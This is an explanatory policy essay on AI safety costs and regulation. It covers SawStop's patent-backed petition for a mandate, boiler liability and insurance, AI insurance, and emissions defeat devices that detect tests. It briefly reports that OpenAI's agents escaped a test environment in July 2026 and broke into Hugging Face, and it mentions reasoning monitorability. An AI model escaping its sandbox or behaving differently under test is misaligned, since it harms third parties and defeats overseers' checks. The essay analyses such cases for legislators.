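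Safety training can cause larger losses in capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. When they trained it on short, blunt refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from about 60 per cent to under 1 per cent, but its average accuracy on maths and science tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the training examples included reasoning, accuracy fell by 7 points, but about 31 per cent of answers were still harmful.

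Later that year, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely avoided this loss by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. So most of the 31 points seem to have been lost because of a crude training method rather than safety itself.

There is no single estimate yet of how much developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that rewarding its R1 model for reasoning in one language, instead of mixing several, slightly reduced performance. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that developers could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. They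 call this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Developers may lose the most by giving up faster ways of reasoning that people could not read, and nobody can measure that loss.

The cost of research is also hard to estimate. Neither the computing power OpenAI promised its safety team nor the much smaller amount it reportedly delivered shows how much research a working method needs. That research has to be paid for only once. If one developer publishes the method, its rivals can use it almost for free, so each developer has some reason to wait for another to do the work.

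### What a three-month delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. The best score on it has lately risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At 14.5 points a year, a three-month delay costs:

14.5 × 3/12 ≈ 3.6 points

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by roughly four months, or about 4.8 points at the same rate. If a leading developer spent three extra months on safety and nobody else did, it would lose three-quarters of its lead over open-weight models.

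The loss over later releases depends on whether the safety work delays the next model. If one team checks the finished model while another builds its successor, every release comes three months late, but the developer remains 3.6 points behind where it would have been. If all development stops during the checks, the loss accumulates. A developer with two such stops a year would fall about 7.2 points further behind every year, or half of the frontier's annual progress. It might recover some of this by buying more computing power.

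Losing a lead affects a developer differently from a higher price. If emission controls add 5 per cent to the price of every car, buyers pay a little more and no carmaker falls behind another. But a lead depends on how rivals perform, so a developer that drops 3.6 points may keep nearly all its customers if it is still ahead, and lose many of them if a rival overtakes it. In the two-firm example at the start, the cost of 2 resembles the higher price, and the further 8 that a firm lost by adopting alone resembles the lost lead.

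If a law delayed every developer by three months, none would fall behind the others, though they could still fall behind foreign rivals the law doesn't cover. The law's real drawback would be that users wait three months longer for better models. Legislators should therefore ask whether a developer's cost estimate for a safety method assumes that its competitors adopt the method too.

### Why present methods cannot price a future one

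Legislators cannot use today's figures to estimate the cost of a method that nobody has invented. Researchers have mostly measured the cost of safeguards that developers can add to an existing model, and developers prefer to adopt the cheap ones. In the early 1960s, American carmakers cut some engine emissions with a simple valve. Nobody could have predicted from its price the cost of the catalytic converter, which needed platinum, unleaded petrol and eventually electronic engine control. A fundamentally safer way of training AI might likewise require new data, new hardware or a less capable kind of model. It could also be cheaper, as some substitutes for CFCs were.

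Choosing the method with the lowest estimated cost creates a further bias. Harrington and colleagues describe it in public works, where planners who choose components by estimated cost tend to pick ones whose costs were underestimated. A regulator that compared ten experimental training methods and required the one with the lowest forecast would run the same risk, especially with the least tested methods.

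The historical record doesn't supply a standard correction for cost forecasts either. Suppose developers forecast that a new method will add 20 per cent to their costs. If they exaggerated as much as carmakers did about California's low-emission cars, the true figure would be 2 per cent. If they underestimated as much as the EPA did for heavy trucks, it would be more than 80 per cent. A technology-forcing law could narrow that range by requiring developers to report how much computing, research, delay and lost capability early trials involved, before the regulator decides whether to keep the deadline.

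## Weighing a company's support for a mandate it would profit from

Companies that would have to pay for a mandate have a reason to exaggerate its cost. But some companies ask for mandates because they hope to profit from them, as DuPont may have done with CFCs. Legislators who trust such a company too much may hand it a monopoly, but if they ignore it, they may lose the witness who knows most about the safer technology.

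### Why companies sometimes want regulation

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a government office that reviewed the cost of proposed regulations. He thought companies would welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

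The theory explains how a rule gains support, but not whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drunkenness even if bootleggers made money from them. Yandle also argues that such rules, good or bad, are hard to repeal because the companies that benefit will defend them.

Two other economists, Steven Salop and David Scheffman, described in 1983 how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. The measure has to raise rivals' costs by more, so that the market price rises by more than the company's own cost per unit does. Suppose a rule costs company A $3 per unit and its rivals $10. If the price rises by $7 and A keeps its customers, A earns $4 more on each unit. If A owns a patent that its rivals need, it can also collect a licence fee from them.

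### A saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented SawStop, a system that stops the blade when it touches a person. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade, which a human body changes much more than dry wood does. When the electronics detect that change, a spring pushes a metal block into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second, and its momentum carries it below the table. The user usually gets a small cut and has to spend $125 to $185 on a new brake cartridge and blade.

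Gass showed the system to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000, according to Day on Torts' *Verdict Affirmed in Table Saw Injury Case*, but they did not adopt it. He and his partners decided to make saws themselves. In April 2003, before they had a saw on the market, they petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all table saws.

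Some of the evidence for a rule came from sources other than SawStop. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the last version of its proposal, estimates that table saw blades caused 49,176 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017. It puts their cost at $3.97 billion, 69 per cent of which is for pain and suffering, valued using jury awards. Amputations made up about 9 per cent of the injuries and more than half the cost.

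Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard had required a better blade guard, but hospital emergency departments still treated about 30,000 of these injuries a year. Many users take the guard off. In a sample of 25 injuries on saws with the new type of guard, 22 happened while the guard was not in use.

CPSC's proposed performance standard would let a saw cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a probe that imitates a finger and moves towards the blade at one metre per second. Researchers at UL, a product-testing organisation, had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need complicated treatment, and CPSC subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin. In CPSC's tests, a SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe.

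CPSC estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That is somewhat too high, because CPSC expected the technology to prevent 90 per cent of injury costs but counted 100 per cent in its final calculation. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

The blade guards are a bigger source of doubt. CPSC's study of 2017 injuries found the risk was about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. If the guard made that difference, many injuries would disappear as old saws wore out. In that case, CPSC wrote, the net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive". CPSC trusted the one-year study less than the injury figures, which had stayed flat, partly because careful people may have been more likely to buy the newer saws.

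### Who would have collected the money

CPSC expected the rule to raise the price of the cheapest table saws from less than $150 to $400 or more. It forecast that sales would fall by 17 to 50 per cent and that the rule would cost $208 million to $401 million a year.

Those costs leave out licence fees, which economists usually treat as a transfer because one company's payment is another's income. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating the cost to society, but it hides how much the company behind the petition could gain. CPSC said it could not estimate the fee.

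The standard let manufacturers choose how to meet it, but SawStop's patents limited their options. Bosch had sold a saw that used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table without ruining the blade. In 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. Another manufacturer, Felder, had a system that detected a hand before it touched the blade, but offered it only on a saw costing more than $25,000.

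The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the trade group for rival manufacturers, claims that some patents appear to cover any system that reacts quickly enough, whatever technology it uses. If so, a performance standard would not have given rivals a way to avoid the patents. According to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*, CPSC's economists wrote that the rule "almost certainly" would lead most manufacturers to license SawStop's technology and some to leave the market. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, describes companies' complaints that SawStop had already refused them licenses.

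In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. But the company owned more than 100 patents, and in May it sued Felder, whose system CPSC had cited as a possible alternative. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper” With Its Patents*, CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) said the lawsuit made SawStop's "true intentions" clear.

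The rival manufacturers also had money at stake. If they admitted the brake was practical, injured customers could more easily argue that a saw without one was defective. A floor installer named Osorio, who injured his hand on a Ryobi saw in 2005, made that argument in court, with Gass as his main expert witness. The jury awarded him $1.5 million, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award in 2011. The jury found Osorio 35 per cent at fault, but this did not reduce his award because the jury also found that Ryobi breached an implied warranty, as Justia's *U.S. 1st Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* explains. SawStop separately sued the large manufacturers, accusing them of conspiring to boycott its technology, and in 2015 another appeals court let part of the lawsuit go ahead.

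CPSC, with Feldman now its acting chairman, announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* lists unnecessary costs, consumer choice and competition among his reasons for withdrawing this and other proposals. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September, and any new attempt would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). By late 2026, 23 years after the petition, none seems to have followed.

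Yandle's theory fits both sides of this dispute. The Consumer Federation of America (2024), which does not sell saws, supported the rule alongside SawStop. The opponents included woodworkers who wanted to choose their own level of risk and manufacturers that wanted to avoid licence fees.

The objection to SawStop's patents was a good reason to change the rule but a weaker reason to abandon it. CPSC could not solve the problem alone because it has no power to license patents. Congress could have given the agency a remedy like the one in the Clean Air Act, which lets a federal court order a patent holder to license its technology on reasonable terms if a company needs it to meet certain emission limits and has no reasonable alternative, and if competition would otherwise suffer.

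### Suppliers that had to compete

Engelhard and other makers of catalytic converters also wanted regulators to create a market for their products. Their testimony helped the EPA answer carmakers who said the exhaust limits were impossible to meet. In 1976 the suppliers formed a trade group, now called the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association, which has continued to support tighter limits.

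But the limits did not guarantee any supplier a sale. Carmakers could buy converters from several companies or look for another method, as Honda did with its engine. Engelhard could profit from the law only by offering carmakers something better or cheaper than the alternatives. Even if a rival had invented a better brake, SawStop could have profited as long as its patents kept the rival's brake off the market.

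### What AI companies ask for

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. Both companies want binding rules. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), the main difference is that the government could block an unsafe model under Anthropic's plan but not under OpenAI's.

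Their records on state laws differ too. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic said that after amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills, and a day later Governor Newsom signed two of them, which created a framework for independent AI audits, according to the opinion newsletter AI Central. By then only a veto could have stopped those two, so OpenAI gave up little by changing its position.

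Political spending is harder to dismiss as public relations. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes strict state AI laws. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation suggests that Anthropic does want regulation, but it doesn't show whether its motive is safety, profit or both.

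Critics think the company's motive is profit. AI Central argues that audits and resident outside evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff, which large developers can easily afford. It adds that open-weight developers could not host evaluators because they have no central organisation. That is true of some volunteer projects but not of companies such as Meta or DeepSeek, which have offices and staff. They would have more trouble after release, because they can't monitor or withdraw the copies that other people run.

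The companies reply that the rules should apply only to the most powerful models. OpenAI's blueprint says regulation should avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that the blueprint doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. A start-up could therefore have to pay for audits and tests just as it became able to compete.

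A comment article in The National offers a less suspicious explanation for such support. Like the two firms in the example at the start, a developer may not want to be the only one to exercise restraint. Support from large developers therefore doesn't show whether a rule is fair to small ones, and legislators have to look at what the bill would do.

### Checks for a legislator

A bill's wording may favour one company without naming its product. For example, if developers had to be able to shut down every copy of a model, nobody could legally release an open-weight model. Legislators might decide that some models are dangerous enough to justify this, but they should make that decision openly.

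They should also find out who owns the technology that rivals would need to comply. They could require a company that asks for a mandate to promise, before the vote, to license every necessary patent at a stated maximum fee. SawStop's offer of one patent fell far short of that. AI developers publish many of their safety methods, so influence over the official tests may matter more than patents. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal AI testing centre develop its methods together with the companies it tests, which would let those companies learn early how to pass.

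A company may also try to choose its regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress in 2022 to assign digital assets to an underfunded agency instead of a stricter one.

The size threshold largely determines whether a rule protects big companies from small ones. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion, 1 per cent from one that earns $500 million and 10 per cent from one that earns $50 million. Under SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the smallest developer would pay nothing, so the law would give it a slight advantage over the others. A threshold based only on computing power could cover a start-up that has raised enough money to train one large model but has hardly any sales.

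A cost estimate for the whole industry can hide these differences. Legislators should ask for separate estimates for large, small and open-weight developers. These should include licence and audit fees, because a fee may put a small company out of business even if it costs society nothing overall.

Claims about a mandate's benefits need evidence from people who wouldn't profit from it. CPSC did fairly well at this by using hospital records and measuring the cuts itself, although it also relied on SawStop's data on more than 7,000 activations. For AI, legislators could ask whether a proposed rule would have prevented the incidents its supporters cite. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI Central notes that the federal proposals that followed included little about how to build a secure test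 environment.

Legislators can also propose an amendment that keeps the safety benefit but removes the company's advantage. They could have asked SawStop to license all its patents cheaply, and they could ask OpenAI to let the government block a release. If the company still supports the bill, its profit motive matters much less. If it withdraws its support, legislators should ask whether the amendment is flawed or would only cost the company money.

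## Using liability and insurance instead of a mandate

Legislators who distrust every company's advice about a mandate can rely on liability instead. American judges often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If a $50 device would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million injury, P × L is $100. A company that leaves the device out saves $50 but can expect to pay an average of $100 in damages.

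Hand had already held a tug owner liable, in 1932, for not equipping its tugs with working radio receivers, then a new device. Two of the tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast in 1928, and radio weather reports would have warned the crews. No statute required receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

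But the receivers were already on sale. Courts seldom hold a company negligent for lacking a device that nobody has made, and in many states a plaintiff who claims a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. So liability can speed up the spread of existing equipment, but it is a weak way to force invention. The advantage of liability is that it adjusts without new legislation. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* explains that when safety gets cheaper, companies have to provide more of it to avoid paying damages.

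Liability also has to outweigh the competitive loss from adopting a safety measure alone. In the two-firm example at the start, a firm lost 10 this way, so it would have to expect more than 10 in damages for not adopting the measure.

Many companies insure against these claims. This weakens the incentive, although a lawsuit still takes up an insured company's staff time and does some damage to its reputation. An insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting equipment, refusing cover until the customer fixes a fault, and charging safer customers less.

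### Steamboat boilers

Most steamboat boiler explosions on America's western rivers happened at or near a dock. The main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so when the boat stopped, the water ran low while the fire kept burning, and the exposed metal weakened. One historian estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

In July 1838 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which combined liability with inspection. If a boiler burst, courts would presume the owner negligent unless he proved otherwise. Crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Owners also had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but the act did not specify what the inspector should check, and the owner paid him $5 a visit.

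*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) concludes that the act had no detectable effect on explosions. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning they had too little money to be worth suing.

In 1852 Congress dropped the presumption of negligence, at the owners' urging, and made inspection much stricter. Federal inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. One safety valve had to be locked in a case so the crew could not tamper with it, and engineers needed a licence.

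Langlois and colleagues projected the pre-1852 trend forward and compared it with what happened. Multiplying their rates by the distance people travelled gives about 130 expected explosions between 1853 and 1860, when there were actually about 47.

The law may not have caused the whole difference. Explosions per mile travelled had been falling since the 1820s, and shortly before 1852 many boats got a separate pump that worked at the dock, better gauges and stronger boiler heads. But when Langlois and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, which suggests that something changed around 1852.

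### Hartford's inspections and the boiler codes

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that hardly anyone supervised them effectively. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had started selling inspection and insurance together in 1866. Munich Re, the German reinsurer that now owns it, says the founders saw the insurance as a guarantee of a good inspection. If an inspector missed a fault, the company would have to pay for the explosion.

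Fitch, an insurance man, described steam boiler insurance around 1916 in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In Hartford's early years, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year if it ran them at 80 pounds per square inch, and up to $60 at higher pressures. Inspection took about half of the premiums. In 1915, inspectors reported 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous.

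Some of those boilers would surely have exploded. It is hard to say how many, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. National explosion counts don't answer the question either, because the number of boilers was growing. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people, and *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts more than 2,000 explosions in about the next ten years.

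Britain relied on private inspection of land boilers for decades. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes a Manchester association that began inspecting its members' boilers in 1855, partly to keep the government from doing it. Of the 635 firms it had invited, 271 had joined by the time it opened. The association thought insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business to insurers that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected. Insurers sometimes skipped inspections for policies small enough that they could afford to risk a claim. Recorded deaths rose from 486 in the 1850s to 710 in the 1860s, though record-keeping had improved and more boilers were in use.

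American locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured when they came under federal rules. Fitch noticed that explosions fell soon after the federal government began to approve the boilers' design and inspection. He had figures for only a year or two, but he worked in insurance and had little reason to flatter the government.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, reported that the boiler had been insured and inspected since 1891 and that an inspector had found no defects the previous December. State law required a plug that would melt if the water ran low, but the water had not run low, and the plug was intact. The probable cause was a crack hidden where two plates overlapped, which no known test could find. The district attorney held nobody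 criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised that type of boiler.

So neither liability nor inspection could deal with the fault, and someone had to change the design. Massachusetts soon wrote rules for building boilers, and in 1915 ASME published a code that required a stronger joint on larger boilers. Forty-nine states have since adopted the code at least in part. An insurer could have demanded that joint earlier, but it would have risked losing customers to a less demanding competitor. Today many states set the rules and let insurers' engineers inspect the boilers.

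### Car crashes and missing airbags

Until the 1960s, carmakers could argue that they had no duty to design cars for crashes because crashing was not a car's intended use. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court ruled that crashes are foreseeable, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. Under this crashworthiness doctrine, the carmaker pays only for the extra injury caused by its design. If a driver would have broken an arm in a well-designed car but a bad design left him paralysed, the carmaker pays for the difference.

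Most states adopted the doctrine, which let people sue over features that no federal standard covered. Insurers also put pressure on carmakers through published ratings. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, began testing crashes in which only the front corner of the car hits something, which federal tests did not include. Of the first 11 cars tested, all mid-sized luxury models, only three got one of the top two ratings. Carmakers redesigned their cars, although no law required it, and within a few years most new models did well on the test.

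A federal standard can also remove liability. Alexis Geier was injured in 1992 in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. Elizabeth Dole's rule was still being phased in for 1987 models, and it let carmakers choose which device to install. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the rule barred her claim, which would have defeated its purpose of gradually introducing a mix of devices. Under the 1966 safety act, complying with a standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the majority held that this provision did not protect claims that conflicted with a federal rule.

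A federal AI law that let developers choose among several safeguards could block lawsuits in the same way. In 2011, however, the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over the choice between two kinds of seat belt, because giving carmakers that choice had not been an important aim of the rule. An AI law could therefore say that its list of safeguards is a minimum and that the freedom to choose among them is not an aim in itself.

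### Liability and innovation

In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research and new products. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation at low and moderate levels and with less only at very high levels, although companies often say that lawsuits discourage new products. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research intensity, which is research spending relative to the size of the business, by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

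Cato Institute (2024) likewise reports surprisingly little evidence that liability discourages innovation in general. But it can when it falls on a supplier that earns little from the product. Around 1990, patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that contained a small amount of its Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents on implants then fell by about a third relative to patents on other medical devices. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position, since it may earn nothing from a company that builds a dangerous product on the model.

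### Harm too large for a company to pay

Steamboat owners were often judgment-proof because they were poor. A rich AI developer can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. Suppose its model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm:

expected harm to society = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

If the company is worth $1 trillion, a court can't take more than that from it:

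expected cost to the company = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

A precaution that costs $3 billion a year and removes the risk is worth $10 billion a year to society but only $1 billion to the company, so the company will refuse it. A start-up worth $10 billion would value the same precaution at $10 million a year.

A mandate can close this gap with a much smaller payment. The precaution costs the company $3 billion and saves it $1 billion in expected damages, so an expected penalty of just over $2 billion a year is enough to make it comply. The government can collect that fine while the company is still solvent and before anyone is hurt.

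### AI lawsuits and AI insurance

The leading AI cases so far concern harm to individuals. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product under product liability law. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and several other families have since brought similar claims.

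Legislators have tried both to expand and to limit liability for AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law, while the RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they publish technical information about their models. Neither bill seems to have passed. The European Union dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. Under those rules, a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove, much as American courts could presume a steamboat owner's negligence after 1838.

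Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion. One reason is that AI claims may all arrive together. A fault in a popular model could affect thousands of insured businesses on the same day, whereas a boiler explosion wrecks one factory.

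Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered losses from underperforming AI since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's model and pays for certain losses if the model's performance later drops. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, most resembles Hartford's early business. It has written a safety standard for AI agents, has agents audited against it and offers insurance for those that pass. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI from ordinary errors and do little about the most serious risks from frontier model developers.

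### Charging developers before a catastrophe

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example above, ordinary liability falls $9 billion a year short of the expected harm. If the company has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a near miss, the extra damages would have to be:

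$9 billion ÷ 0.05 = $180 billion

The company would then expect to pay $10 billion a year in all, so it would buy the $3 billion precaution if it also prevented the near misses. A precaution that prevented only the catastrophe would still save the company just $1 billion. Weil would therefore apply the damages to accidents that the same precautions would have prevented.

Proof is the main difficulty. A court applying this idea to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have had to estimate the chance that a similar failure would cause a catastrophe. If one expert put that chance at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 0.001 per cent, the damages in the example would be $180 billion or $1.8 billion. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards much above nine times the actual damages are constitutional. At that ratio, $180 billion would require $20 billion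 of actual harm, far more than a near miss would cause. Courts usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, so Weil's plan probably needs legislation.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would change the behaviour of small developers most. If the start-up worth $10 billion had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 0.1 per cent risk would be $100 million a year, ten times what it would otherwise expect to lose. But insurers have no AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas Hartford had well over a hundred explosions a year. An insurer might guess the price or refuse to sell, and a refusal would in effect ban the developer. No insurer could cover $10 trillion, because the world's reinsurers together hold less than $1 trillion in capital.

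American law deals with this problem for nuclear power by spreading the cost of an accident among reactor operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further harm. Because operators may have to pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. But operators don't pay for harm above the cap, so a similar scheme for AI could weaken developers' incentive to prevent the harm that legislators fear most.

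Cristian Trout, who writes on AI insurance, proposed a way round this in 2024. The government would insure developers against catastrophes and charge each one a yearly fee based on its risk. In the example, the fee for the uncovered $9 trillion would be $9 billion, and it would fall to nothing if the developer removed the risk. Panels of experts would estimate the risk and be paid in a way designed to reward honest answers. Their estimates could still be badly wrong, but the developer would pay even in years without an accident.

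The limits of liability matter most for irreversible harm. If a catastrophe killed millions of people, damages could not compensate them, and there might be no working court to award any. Charging a fee in advance avoids this problem, but a public body then has to judge how dangerous each model is and which precautions reduce the danger, as it would when writing a mandate.

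## Checking that required equipment works outside the test

Someone has to measure a danger before a government can charge for it or forbid it. American regulators measure car exhaust with a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds, originally based on a commute in Los Angeles, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car goes through the same pattern, so a manufacturer whose car fails can't easily blame the conditions. The airbag rule lost in court in 1972 because its test dummy wasn't consistent enough to rule out that kind of objection.

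But a manufacturer that knows the test can design for it. It may concentrate on the speeds the test includes, or program the engine to run cleanly only in test conditions. The Clean Air Act forbids defeat devices, which make a product comply during a test but not in ordinary use. The EPA's definition covers anything that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, whatever the manufacturer's motive, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

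The emissions test ran with the car's climate control off. In 1995 General Motors settled for $45 million over 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998).

### Truck engines in 1998

The test for truck engines lasted 20 minutes and simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Long-distance trucks spend most of their time at a steady highway speed. At that speed, the engines' software changed the timing of fuel injection, which saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as three times the limit. The EPA discovered this in 1997, when it tested one company's engine.

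In October 1998 seven manufacturers with 95 per cent of the American market settled. They had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted more than 1.3 million tons of extra nitrogen oxides in 1998. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that the manufacturers denied breaking the law and claimed that the EPA already knew about the problem with the test. The gap in the test was the EPA's responsibility, but the government also alleged that the companies had not properly disclosed the software.

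The civil penalties came to $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine. If the software cut fuel use by just 1 per cent, it would save the owner of a truck that burned 15,000 gallons of diesel a year $150 a year, at roughly $1 a gallon. The whole settlement cost over $1 billion, or about $770 an engine, but most of that paid for cleaner engines and other work to reduce pollution.

The settlements also changed how engines were tested. According to the Federal Register notices, Detroit Diesel, Mack and Renault had to meet limits on a second laboratory test, run at steady speeds, and "not-to-exceed" limits in real-world operation. Navistar had to join a programme that tested engines already in use. Engineers needed portable instruments to measure exhaust on the road, and a team at West Virginia University pioneered this testing as part of the settlements.

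### Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The council hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean under strict rules. David Carder, who led the university's research team, had worked on the portable equipment after 1998, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*.

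The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. In the laboratory, both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so Volkswagen could not plausibly argue that this was impossible for a diesel car.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next diesel models, the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, including about 590,000 in the United States.

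In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each American car. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners.

Volkswagen and the engine industry both got into trouble again after smaller penalties. Volkswagen had settled an earlier defeat-device complaint for $120,000 in 1974. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 case, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over pickup engines, without admitting wrongdoing. Local News Matters describes this as the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act.

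After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA warned carmakers it would add tests they couldn't predict. From 2017, the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted much less in ordinary traffic than earlier ones.

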